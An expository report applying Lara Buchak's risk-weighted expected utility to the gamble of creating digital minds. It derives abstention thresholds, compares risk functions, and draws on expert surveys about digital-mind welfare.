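# How the choice of risk function settles risk-weighted verdicts on creating digital minds

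## The gamble on digital minds and the theory of risk-weighted expected utility

A digital mind is a computer-based system with experiences that can go well or badly for it. No one knows whether any exist yet. If people learn to make such minds, they could make enormous numbers of them, with lives that might be very good or very bad. One way to model the decision is as a choice between creating no digital minds and taking a gamble with a large chance of flourishing on a vast scale and a small chance of suffering on a vast scale.

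The standard rule in decision theory for valuing a gamble like this is expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a more general rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), under which a chooser can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. How much more depends on the chooser's "risk function". Under Buchak's theory, two people who agree on every probability and value in the gamble can still rationally disagree about whether to take it.

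No published work seems to apply the theory to exactly this gamble, so the calculations for it below are this report's own, based on Buchak's formula.

### Why the stakes are large in both directions

Most of the scale comes from ordinary facts about software. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) points out that anyone with the hardware can copy a program quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population does in centuries. Computer clocks also tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that humanlike digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. If such a mind lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, on their view its well-being depends on the subjective years.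 They also expect a year of good life to cost far less for a digital mind than for a biological human.

But Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, argues that if copying is cheap and some of the copies can suffer, we could easily end up with trillions of suffering beings. For example, he argues, if ChatGPT were sentient and suffered a little in every conversation on an unpleasant topic, the total suffering would be enormous.

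Copying and speed enlarge both the good outcome and the bad one, but they don't determine how the two compare, which is what matters for a decision about the gamble. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution may have made the worst pains more intense per second than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its remaining chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Engineers could instead build minds whose pleasures are as rewarding as the worst torments are bad. But minds outside the human range could also suffer more than we do. Shulman and Bostrom mention misery as well as bliss outside human experience, and there is little reason to think that the kinds of suffering we know are the worst possible.

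Vast suffering could also come about without cruelty, because nobody noticed it. Dung gives several reasons why we cannot at present tell which machines would suffer. Scientists disagree about the correct theory of consciousness. Most of the theories are too vague to yield clear answers about machines, and a process necessary for consciousness in humans might not be necessary elsewhere. Outward signs are also unreliable, because a builder can usually make a system that shows any proposed sign without the inner organization the sign was meant to track. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), an early attempt to estimate the probability that various systems are conscious, finds strong support for consciousness in chickens, while its evidence against consciousness in large language models is "not decisive". A developer who cannot tell whether a system feels anything can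 hardly tell whether what it feels is pleasant.

### The gamble, and what surveys say about it

Write G for the value of vast flourishing and −B for the value of vast suffering, where G and B are both positive.

| Option | With probability 1 − ε | With probability ε |
|---|---|---|
| Create digital minds | G | −B |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

The catastrophe probability, ε, is small. Abstention, the choice not to create digital minds, has value 0 by convention, so G and B measure the gain and the loss relative to a world without these minds. The stake ratio is B/G. A ratio of 10 means that the suffering would be ten times as bad as the flourishing would be good.

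Caviola and Saad (2025) provide the fullest evidence on what informed people expect. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, they surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% that someone will ever create one, with a 20% chance of creation by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

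The survey asked participants to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040, and to estimate how long the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would take to match that of a given number of humans. The median answers were five years for a billion humans and ten years for a trillion. Some participants expected much slower growth, and the mean for a billion was 89 years even without those who answered "never". Welfare capacity is the capacity to be benefited or harmed, so these estimates indicate how much is at stake but not whether the minds would fare well.

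In a separate question, participants rated the net welfare they expected for all digital minds ten years after the first one, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The median of the 52 answers was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and 20% expected a negative total. The optimists thought that developers would design for happiness, that happier systems might be more productive and easier to sell, and that digital minds might be able to modify themselves to avoid bad experiences. The pessimists expected that developers would optimize for usefulness and neglect welfare, that users would treat the minds as tools, and that training itself would be painful for them.

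The 20% is the share of respondents who expected a net negative total. It is not an estimate of ε, because respondents were never asked for the probability of vast suffering. Someone who answered "slightly positive" could think the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in four. Respondents were also asked for net welfare in expectation, so those who followed the question had already averaged the terrible possibilities together with the rest, whereas a chooser who wants to give those possibilities extra weight needs to see them separately.

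Caviola and Saad also asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, setting aside whether anyone could enforce it. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5 and the most common was 6. Only 8 of the 65 respondents thought it bad. This is some evidence of caution, but I would not count it as support for abstention, because a pause until 2040 would only delay the creation of digital minds.

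Supporters of a temporary ban on creating digital minds wanted time to work out how to make such minds happy and to build institutions for them, and they thought little would be lost by waiting. One objection was that the ban might become permanent, which would be a great loss if the existence of digital minds were a great good.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, and most participants reported some connection to effective altruism, the forum LessWrong or AI safety. The participants' forecasts of timing look less unusual when Caviola and Saad compare them with a survey of 582 AI researchers, who gave a median probability of 25% that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034 and 70% that they would exist by 2100.

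Later surveys have been narrower. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers gathered 247 responses through two consciousness conferences in 2025. When asked which groups have some conscious members, 6% of respondents picked current AI systems and 39% picked future ones. There was no option for the undecided. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* reports that, of 1,202 participants in the United States, 45% thought it impossible for future AI to become conscious and 23% thought it possible. Neither result bears on whether such minds would be happy. In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds*, Caviola said the goal is to repeat the expert survey and look at trends, but no repeat seems to have appeared yet.

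Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He counts systems by traits that an observer can check, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence, so his figures cover systems that might have experiences and leave open how many do. He also notes that unlikely scenarios with very many minds would influence the expected total most, which matters for any calculation that uses averages.

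Nobody has measured ε or the stake ratio B/G. It is unclear how anyone could measure the stake ratio, because that would require comparing happiness and suffering across minds unlike any we know, and some of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that such comparisons make sense. We can still use decision theory to work out whether the chooser should create digital minds, given a value of ε, a stake ratio and a risk function.

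The model also simplifies the world by allowing only two outcomes, when real outcomes would include many mediocre or mixed results. It assumes a single chooser who knows what is at stake, but Caviola and Saad's participants gave a median estimate of only 37% for the share of digital minds that people would create intentionally. Their answers clustered near none, half and all.

### From expected utility to risk-weighted expected utility

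Dung calls a risk high when the product of its probability and its harm is large, and his own proposal for dealing with AI suffering relies partly on maximizing expected value. That product is the building block of expected utility. For the gamble on digital minds, the expected utility of creating them is

(1 − ε)G − εB.

"Utility" here means how good an outcome is. Buchak's theory is primarily about a person's preferences, but it can also be applied to moral choices. One can take the moral value of outcomes as known and use it as the utility function, or define moral value as the utility function that represents a perfectly moral chooser's preferences, and the arithmetic is the same either way.

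Buchak introduces her rule with the example of a trip to the beach. The weather will be cold with probability 0.2, warm with probability 0.4 and hot with probability 0.4, and the trip is worth 2, 3 and 6 units of utility respectively. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.

One can also reach 4 by starting with the worst outcome and adding the possible gains. Whatever the weather, the trip yields at least 2. It has a 0.8 probability (warm or hot) of yielding at least 1 more, and a 0.4 probability (hot) of yielding another 3 on top of that. Multiplying each gain by its probability gives a total of 2 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 4. This only rearranges the expected utility calculation. Buchak's rule differs only in applying the risk function, r, to each of those probabilities before multiplying. With r(p) = p², the 0.8 becomes 0.64 and the 0.4 becomes 0.16.

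| Step | Extra utility | Chance of at least this much | Contribution to expected utility | Contribution to REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| At least 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| At least 6 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Total | | | 4 | 3.12 |

In general, put the outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁ up to uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting at least uᵢ. Then

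REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

Grouping the terms of the beach sum by outcome gives the weight of each kind of weather. Cold weather, with a probability of 0.2, gets a weight of 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Warm and hot weather each have a probability of 0.4, but warm gets 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48 and hot gets 0.16. Warm weather counts three times as much because it ranks below hot weather. Economists call such models rank-dependent.

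The theory places few constraints on r. It must assign each probability a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and it must never fall as p rises (some versions require it always to rise). Because of the two endpoints, an impossible gain counts for nothing and a certain one counts in full, so a sure thing is worth its utility. Because r never falls, a better chance of reaching some level of utility can never make a gamble worse.

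Within those limits, r can take any shape. If r(p) = p, REU is expected utility. If r is strictly convex, meaning that its graph gets steeper from left to right, then r(p) is less than p for every probability between 0 and 1, and the shortfall is proportionally larger for less likely gains. Under r(p) = p², for example, a probability of 0.8 loses a fifth of its weight and a probability of 0.4 loses three fifths. Buchak calls a chooser with a strictly convex risk function risk-avoidant. A chooser with a strictly concave function is risk-inclined and gives the better outcomes extra weight. A function can also be convex over some probabilities and concave over others.

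Risk weighting differs from the risk aversion that expected utility theory already allows. Under expected utility theory, a person who gets less utility from each extra dollar can turn down some fair bets in money. But she must be indifferent between 50 units of utility for certain and an even chance of 25 or 75, since both average 50. Under risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p², the bet is worth 25 + 0.25 × 50 = 37.5, so she prefers the certain 50. In the gamble on digital minds, G and B are already amounts of value. Anyone who thinks the second trillion happy lives would add less value than the first should therefore include that in G before applying the risk function.

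The beachgoer with r(p) = p² still believes that the chance of warm or hot weather is 0.8, so her convex risk function does not make her a pessimist. It sets how much that chance counts in the overall value of the trip, and Buchak argues that rationality does not settle how much it should count. One person may care most about how things go if they turn out badly, while another may accept a worse worst case for a chance at the best outcome, even if both know exactly what they want and how likely each option is to deliver it. On Buchak's view, rationality requires only that a person maximize REU with a risk function that meets the conditions above. Other philosophers reject this, some because of what risk aversion would imply about human extinction.

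REU needs a definite value for ε. A chooser who can't name one faces what decision theorists call ambiguity, and Buchak separates her attitude to ambiguity from her attitude to risk. One method is to calculate the REU for every value of ε that seems credible, then weigh the highest result against the lowest. A chooser who is wary of ambiguity will give more weight to the lowest, whatever the shape of her risk function.

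For the gamble on digital minds, the formula has only two steps. The chooser gets at least −B for certain, and with probability 1 − ε she climbs from there to G, a rise of B + G. So

REU of creating = −B + r(1 − ε)(B + G).

Flourishing gets the weight r(1 − ε), and suffering gets the remaining weight, 1 − r(1 − ε). She should abstain if the weighted sum of their values is below zero.

### The Allais choices

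The best-known argument for allowing such weights comes from a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In a common version, the first choice is between A and B, and the second is between C and D.

| Option | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. They would rather have the certain million than risk getting nothing, but when they will probably get nothing either way, they choose the bigger prize.

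No one who maximizes expected utility can prefer both A to B and D to C. Let $0 have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of x. Preferring A to B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10x, so x must be below 1.1. Preferring D to C requires 0.10x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1. The preferences conflict because moving from A to B makes the same change as moving from C to D. Both moves replace an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The other 89% is the same within each pair, so it doesn't affect which option has the higher expected utility.

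Under REU it need not cancel. With r(p) = p² again, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10²(x − 1), or 0.9801 + 0.01(x − 1), so A is better than B if x is below 2.99. C is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and D is worth 0.01x, so D is better than C if x is above 1.21. Anyone with this risk function for whom $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much as $1 million will therefore make both of the common choices. If $5 million is worth 2, for instance, A is worth 1 to B's 0.9901, and D is worth 0.02 to C's 0.0121. The choices also depend on how much a person values the money. Someone with the same risk function who valued every dollar equally would have x = 5 and would choose B, which would be worth 1.0201.

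The pairs differ in the probability from which the percentage point is subtracted. Going from A to B lowers the chance of getting at least $1 million from 100% to 99%, which reduces its weight under p² by 0.0199. Going from C to D lowers that chance from 11% to 10%, which reduces its weight by only 0.0021, about a tenth as much.

Some defenders of expected utility say that the common choices are a mistake. Others say that the table misdescribes the prizes, because getting nothing after turning down a certain million brings regret, which makes it worse than merely getting nothing. Once the utilities include that regret, they argue, the choices no longer conflict with expected utility. Buchak instead treats the choices as the real preferences of someone who cares about more than the average.

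In the two-outcome gamble, creating digital minds has much the same structure as B. Abstaining gives a certain result, while creating gives a better one with probability close to 1 and a catastrophe otherwise. The chance of catastrophe lowers the probability of the better result from 1 to just below it, and a convex risk function is steepest in that range.

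## The threshold for abstaining in a two-outcome gamble

Creating digital minds has a risk-weighted expected utility of −B + r(1 − ε)(B + G), and abstaining has a value of 0. Someone who follows Buchak's rule should therefore abstain when r(1 − ε)(B + G) is less than B. Dividing both sides by B + G gives

r(1 − ε) < B/(G + B).

The left side is the weight she gives to flourishing, and the right side is the fraction of the distance between the two outcomes that lies below the value of abstaining. If the suffering would be nine times as bad as the flourishing would be good, nine tenths of that distance lies below zero, the value of abstaining, so flourishing needs a weight of at least 0.9 for the gamble to be no worse than abstaining.

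The rule is easier to use in terms of the catastrophe weight, w, which is 1 − r(1 − ε). The gamble is then worth (1 − w)G − wB, and she should abstain when

B/G > (1 − w)/w.

The right side is the critical stake ratio. Under expected utility, w equals ε, so a 1% chance of catastrophe gives a critical ratio of 0.99/0.01 = 99. A strictly convex risk function makes w larger than ε and lowers the ratio.

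*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) works through a bet that can be used to check the threshold rule. The chooser wins 200 if a fair coin lands heads and loses 100 if it lands tails. The bet's expected utility is 50, but with r(p) = p² its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25, so the chooser should refuse. The threshold rule gives the same result. The bad outcome has a probability of one half but a weight of 0.75, which makes the critical ratio of loss to gain one third, and the loss in this bet is half the gain.

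The rule uses the risk function only at 1 − ε, so two people whose risk functions agree there will make the same choice, even if the functions differ everywhere else.

### How much risk avoidance it takes

The simplest family of risk functions to try is r(p) = p^k. Setting k = 1 gives expected utility, and a larger k means more risk avoidance. (In a sentence of their appendix Clatterbuck and colleagues have this the wrong way round, although their worked example is right.) The catastrophe weight is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. To find the k at which a chooser becomes indifferent for a given stake ratio, set (1 − ε)^k equal to B/(G + B) and take logarithms:

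k = ln(1 + G/B) / −ln(1 − ε).

The table applies these formulas to three values of ε.

| ε | Critical stake ratio, k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 | k needed to abstain if B/G = 10 | k needed if B/G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 666 | 499 | 95 | 693 |
| 1% | 99 | 66 | 49 | 9.5 | 69 |
| 10% | 9 | 5.8 | 4.3 | None: expected utility already says abstain | 6.6 |

If ε = 1% and the suffering would be 60 times as bad as the flourishing would be good (G = 1, B = 60), the gamble is worth 0.39 to someone who maximizes expected utility, about 0.09 to someone with k = 1.5 and about −0.21 to someone with k = 2. Only the last should abstain. For stake ratios between about 49 and 99, moving from expected utility to k = 2 changes the verdict from taking the gamble to abstaining. At a ratio of 10, the gamble is clearly worth taking in both cases.

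The weight on suffering, w, is roughly k times ε, the probability of suffering. The curve p^k has a slope of k at p = 1, so lowering the probability of flourishing from 1 to 1 − ε reduces its weight by about kε. With k = 2 and ε = 1%, the exact weight on suffering is 0.0199, so someone with k = 2 treats the 1% chance almost exactly as an expected utility maximizer would treat a 2% chance. The approximation fails once kε is no longer small (at k = 69 and ε = 1%, it gives 0.69, when the true weight is about one half), but it works for the values of k that people usually discuss.

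A tenfold disagreement about ε therefore matters far more than one between k = 1 and k = 2. Since nobody has measured ε, it may be more practical to fix the stake ratio and find the catastrophe probability at which the verdict changes. With equal stakes, a chooser with k = 2 should abstain once ε passes 29%, compared with 50% under expected utility. With B/G = 10, these thresholds fall to 4.7% and 9.1%.

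Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, assumes equal stakes, meaning that a long miserable human future would be exactly as bad as a long happy one would be good. He also gives the happy future a 99% chance, conditional on one of the two occurring. These assumptions correspond to B/G = 1 and ε = 1%. If these were the only possible futures, a chooser would need a k of about 69 before preferring to have neither. Pettigrew's full model also includes extinction and a mediocre future, which gives mild risk aversion much more influence.

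*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) reports Buchak's suggestion that a person can reasonably care about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half, but not much more. At that limit, r(½) is about 1/6, which a power function satisfies when k is about 2.6. The critical stake ratio at ε = 1% is then about 38. Someone with k = 9.5 would care about the worse half more than 700 times as much as the better half, and with k = 69 the multiple would have 21 digits. If Buchak's limit is even roughly right, no reasonable power function recommends abstention at a stake ratio of 10 or less when the catastrophe has a 1% chance.

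That conclusion depends on the choice of power functions. Other families of risk function can satisfy the same limit on r(½) while giving the last percentage point before certainty much more weight. The extreme case is a chooser who looks only at the worst possible outcome. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, represents her with a function that is 0 for every probability below 1. This chooser's w is 1 and her critical ratio is 0, so she abstains if there is any chance of suffering, and cutting that chance from 1% to one in a trillion would not change her decision.

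Risk avoidance has much more effect when the chance of a bad outcome is large. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) discuss a prospective parent whose child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life. If the happy life would be as good as the unhappy one would be bad, and the alternative is no child, the two options have equal expected utility. Any strictly convex risk function then makes having the child the worse option, even if k is only 1.01.

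### Why scale makes no difference

Suppose there would be a trillion digital minds instead of a billion, with the same quality of life in each outcome. G and B both grow a thousandfold, so the stake ratio doesn't change. −B + r(1 − ε)(B + G) also grows a thousandfold, so it keeps its sign. In the example with B/G = 60, the chooser with k = 2 should still abstain, and the chooser with k = 1.5 should still create the minds.

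Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which of two gambles ranks higher. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, notes that a person's preferences determine her risk function uniquely but determine her utilities only up to such changes. We can therefore give abstention a value of 0 without affecting the ranking. The ranking depends on how far each outcome lies from abstention relative to the other, which stays the same when the units or zero point change.

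Arguments about digital suffering often appeal to scale. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), the suffering of billions or trillions of sentient AIs could exceed all the suffering humans have ever inflicted on others. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines a "net suffering risk" as the probability that a type of AI is conscious, multiplied by the size of its population and by the degree of suffering it might undergo. This formula supports a case for extending moral consideration to AI systems that may be conscious, and looking only at harm is reasonable for that purpose. But the formula would be a poor guide to whether to create the systems, because population size also multiplies the happiness in the good outcome.

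Astronomical numbers can still matter by changing the stake ratio, if the two outcomes contain different numbers of digital minds. If a society that neglected its digital minds would make ten times as many of them as a society that cared for them, the stake ratio would be ten times higher than a comparison of individual lives suggests. Someone who makes this argument would need a reason to expect more minds in the bad future than in the good one.

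Two bets from Clatterbuck and colleagues show how easy it is to confuse the size of the stakes with the ratio of loss to gain. In the first, the chooser wins 10 or loses 1 on a coin flip. In the second, she wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but the second seems much worse, and it is worse for a chooser with r(p) = p², who values the first at 1.75 and the second at about −500,000. She rejects the second because the loss has gone from a tenth of the gain to almost as much as the gain. If both amounts in the first bet were multiplied by 100,000, she would still accept it.

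Some philosophers think this is a defect in the theory. Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, object that neither expected utility nor Buchak's rule lets a person's attitude to risk depend on the stakes, so that risk must matter in the same way when she gambles with loose change as when she gambles with millions. They defend a theory in which an outcome's weight depends on how good it is as well as how likely it is. Write v for that weight. Applied to the gamble on digital minds, their theory makes the critical stake ratio

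((1 − ε)/ε) × v(G)/v(−B).

A risk-averse chooser gives better outcomes less weight, so the second fraction is below 1. If that fraction shrinks as both outcomes grow, the chooser could accept the gamble for a thousand minds and refuse it for a trillion. How quickly the fraction shrinks depends on v.

People's attitudes to risk seem to vary with the stakes. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) connects this pattern with imprecision in how people think about gambles. If imprecision is the source, there is little reason to build the pattern into a theory of how people should choose. The intuition about loose change may also come partly from the fact that losing a fortune, unlike losing a dollar, can ruin a person's life. In the gamble on digital minds, G and B should already include any such difference.

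### Diminishing value

A chooser who thinks each extra happy life adds less value than the one before can turn down the same gamble as a risk-avoidant chooser, so we can't tell them apart from one choice. But her choices would depend on scale. Suppose she thinks the value of flourishing grows with the square root of the number of happy minds, while the badness of suffering grows in direct proportion to the number who suffer. If the stake ratio is 10 with a billion minds, it is 100 with a hundred billion, since G has grown tenfold and B a hundredfold. At ε = 1% she should take the smaller gamble and refuse the larger one, even though she is not risk-avoidant. Astronomical scale can favour abstention in this way, but this requires a view about the value of additional happy lives that many people who care about the long-run future reject.

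Diminishing value and risk avoidance also have different implications for other gambles. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who maximize expected utility and get less utility from each extra dollar. If such a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however wealthy she was, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Hardly anyone is that cautious. A person who values every dollar equally and has r(½) = 0.47 also refuses the first bet, but she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,200. The invariance that Williamson and Bottomley dislike is an advantage here, because her caution about small bets doesn't commit her to absurd caution about large ones.

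### Counting suffering more heavily

Many people think that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. The simplest way to represent this is to multiply B by some number m and then maximize expected utility. The critical stake ratio becomes (1 − ε)/(mε), with B/G as it stood before the multiplication. Setting this equal to (1 − w)/w shows which multiplier gives the same verdict as a given risk function:

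m = ((1 − ε)/ε) × w/(1 − w).

For k = 2 this simplifies to (2 − ε)/(1 − ε), or 2.01 when ε is 1%. So in the two-outcome gamble, a chooser with r(p) = p² makes the same choices as an expected utility maximizer who gives suffering about double weight. Someone can hold both views, in which case her critical ratio falls to about 25.

But no single multiplier matches the risk function at every probability. The multiplier that matches k = 2 is 2.11 when ε is 10% and 3 when ε is 50%. The multiplier and the risk function differ more sharply when nothing is uncertain.

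A hypothetical plan would create a million digital minds. Each happy life is worth 1 and each life of suffering is worth −60. In one version, there is a 99% chance that all the minds are happy and a 1% chance that they all suffer. In another, it is certain that exactly 10,000 will suffer and the other 990,000 will be happy.

| | 1% chance that all suffer | Exactly 1% certain to suffer |
|---|---|---|
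| Expected utility | 390,000 | 390,000 |
| REU with r(p) = p² | −213,900 | 390,000 |
| Expected utility, suffering counted twice | −210,000 | −210,000 |

When an outcome is certain, its REU equals its utility, so the shape of the risk function doesn't matter. Even a chooser who looks only at the worst case should go ahead with the second plan, since its worst case is a total of 390,000. Someone who counts suffering twice should reject both plans, because she objects to the suffering itself, whether it is risked or certain.

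Anyone drawn to abstention can use the second plan to test her reasons. If she still objects when she knows exactly how many minds will suffer, risk avoidance is at most part of her reason. The case is also realistic, since Caviola and Saad note that digital minds could do well on balance while some of them suffered catastrophes. Such a future would count as flourishing in the two-outcome model if the total were high enough, and no risk function applied to the total would count against it.

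A chooser could instead apply the risk function to each mind's prospects separately and add up the results. Mogensen compares the two procedures using two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who each have a welfare of 5. A coin flip would give one of them 11 and the other 0. The flip is certain to raise the total from 10 to 11, so a chooser who applies r(p) = p² to the total should flip the coin. But the flip is worth only 0.5² × 11 = 2.75 to each person, and these values add up to 5.5, which is less than the current 10. A chooser who applies the function to each person separately should therefore not flip the coin.

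The same procedure would reverse the verdict on the plan with 10,000 certain victims. If each mind has a 1% chance of being one of them, its prospects are worth about −0.21, and a million such prospects add up to −213,900, the same total as in the plan where all share one fate. Mogensen points out that if total welfare is the right measure of how good an outcome is, the coin flip is certain to turn out better than leaving things alone, so someone who refuses it must care about something besides the value of outcomes.

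## How steeply the risk function rises near certainty

Buchak's suggested limit on reasonable caution, r(½) = 1/6, fully determines a power function. Many other convex functions meet the same limit, and they can assign very different weights to a 99% chance.

The catastrophe weight, w = 1 − r(1 − ε), is the amount by which the risk function r rises between 1 − ε and 1. It therefore equals ε times the average slope of r over that interval. Under expected utility, the slope is 1 everywhere. If the average slope over the last percentage point is 3 instead, a 1% chance of vast suffering has a weight of 3%, and the critical stake ratio falls from 99 to about 32. A convex risk function is steepest just below 1, but convexity alone doesn't determine how steep it is there.

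Lottery tickets make the slope easier to picture. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) shows how to work out a person's risk function from the bets she would accept. We first find a lottery of, say, 100 tickets that she considers fair, which we can check by asking whether she minds which ticket carries the prize. We then offer her the prize if any of the first 99 tickets wins, and look for the certain amount that she values equally. If the prize is $1 and every dollar is worth the same to her, that amount is r(0.99) dollars. In Neth's example, Bob would pay at most 10 cents for a coin flip that pays $1, so his r(½) is 0.1.

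In this lottery, with ε = 1%, the catastrophe weight w is what a chooser who already holds 99 of the 100 tickets would pay for the last one. Someone who maximizes expected utility would pay one cent, the same as for any other ticket. A risk-avoidant chooser would pay more, because the last ticket turns a 99% chance of winning into a guarantee.

### Five functions with the same value for a coin flip

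Each of the following five functions has one adjustable number, set so that r(½) = 1/6. A chooser using any of them would therefore pay about 17 cents for a 50% chance of $1.

Expected shortfall is the average of the worst outcomes, up to some share α of the total probability. Anunrojwong, Iyer and Lingenbrink (2022), in *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents*, list it among the commonly studied risk measures in mathematical finance, though they warn that what makes a measure good for managing portfolios may not matter for describing how people decide. Its risk function is 0 up to p = 1 − α and then rises in a straight line:

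r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)/α for p above 1 − α.

Setting r(½) = 1/6 gives α = 0.6. A chooser with this risk function averages the outcomes in the worst 60% of the probability distribution and ignores those in the best 40%.

The power function, r(p) = p^k, is the usual choice in philosophy. Buchak illustrates her theory with k = 2, and Pettigrew uses k = 1.5 for a moderately risk-averse person. Here k has to be log₂ 6, or about 2.585.

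The exponential function is

r(p) = (e^(λp) − 1)/(e^λ − 1), with λ above 0.

The slope of the exponential risk function r(p) = (e^(λp) − 1)/(e^λ − 1) grows by the same percentage with every percentage point of probability. Some risk measures in finance use weights of this kind, which fall exponentially from the worst result to the best. For r(½) to be 1/6, e^(λ/2) must be 5, so λ is about 3.22 and r(p) = (25^p − 1)/24.

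The proportional hazards function comes from insurance, where actuaries use it to set premiums that allow for rare, large claims. It is

r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^a, with a between 0 and 1.

In the two-outcome gamble, w is ε^a. Raising a probability to a power below 1 makes it larger, and smaller probabilities grow by a greater proportion. The coin flip requires a = 0.263.

The last function is r(p) = bp for every p below 1, with a jump to r(1) = 1 at certainty. A chooser with this function values a gamble at b times its expected utility plus 1 − b times its worst outcome. The coin flip requires b = 1/3, so she gives two thirds of the weight to the worst outcome, however unlikely it is. Setting b = 0 gives maximin, the rule of judging a gamble only by its worst outcome.

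| Risk function | Setting for r(½) = 1/6 | Value of 99 tickets in 100 | Critical stake ratio, ε = 1% | Critical stake ratio, ε = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shortfall | α = 0.6 | $0.983 | 59 | 600,000 |
| Power | k = 2.585 | $0.974 | 38 | 387,000 |
| Exponential | λ = 3.22 | $0.967 | 29 | 298,000 |
| Proportional hazards | a = 0.263 | $0.702 | 2.4 | 37 |
| Jump | b = 1/3 | $0.33 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

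The exponential entry for ε = 1% uses r(0.99) = (25^0.99 − 1)/24 = (24.208 − 1)/24 = 0.9670, so w is 0.0330. The critical stake ratio is (1 − w)/w = 0.9670/0.0330, or about 29.

For proportional hazards at the same ε, w is 0.01^0.263 = 0.298, and the critical stake ratio is 0.702/0.298, or about 2.4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000, to one in a million, shrinks w only by a factor of 10,000^0.263, or about 11, to 0.0264. The critical stake ratio is then 0.9736/0.0264, or about 37.

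Suppose the flourishing would have value G = 1, the suffering would have disvalue B = 10, and the probability of suffering is ε = 1%. Creating digital minds is then worth 0.82 under expected shortfall, 0.72 under the power function and 0.64 under the exponential function, all fairly close to its expected utility of 0.89. It is worth −2.3 under proportional hazards and −6.4 under the jump function. Choosers with either of these last two functions should therefore abstain, even though all five choosers have the same attitude to a coin flip.

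The chooser with the proportional hazards function would rather have 71 cents for certain than a 99% chance of a dollar, and the chooser with the jump function would take even 34 cents over that chance. Few people would admit to either preference about a dollar. Anyone who uses one of these functions for digital minds also has to accept what it implies for small sums, unless she follows Williamson and Bottomley in letting attitudes to risk depend on the stakes.

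### How much a coin flip can settle

If a chooser's risk function is convex, the value c = r(½) bounds the catastrophe weight above and below. When ε is at most ½, two straight lines give these bounds.

The graph of a convex function never rises above a chord, the straight line between two points on the graph. The chord from (½, c) to (1, 1) has a slope of 2(1 − c), so at 1 − ε its height is 1 − 2ε(1 − c). The risk function can be no higher than that, so w is at least 2ε(1 − c).

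Beyond the ends of a chord, a convex function never falls below the same line extended. The chord from (0, 0) to (½, c) has a slope of 2c, so if we extend it to 1 − ε it reaches 2c(1 − ε). The risk function can be no lower than that, which means that w is at most 1 − 2c(1 − ε). Together,

2ε(1 − c) ≤ w ≤ 1 − 2c(1 − ε).

With c = 1/6 and ε = 1%, the expected shortfall function gives w = 0.0167 and a critical stake ratio of 59, while the jump function gives w = 0.67 and a ratio of 0.49. Between ½ and 1, the expected shortfall function follows the upper chord, and the jump function follows the lower line until it jumps to 1 at certainty. Every convex function with the same r(½) gives a critical ratio within the range set by these two.

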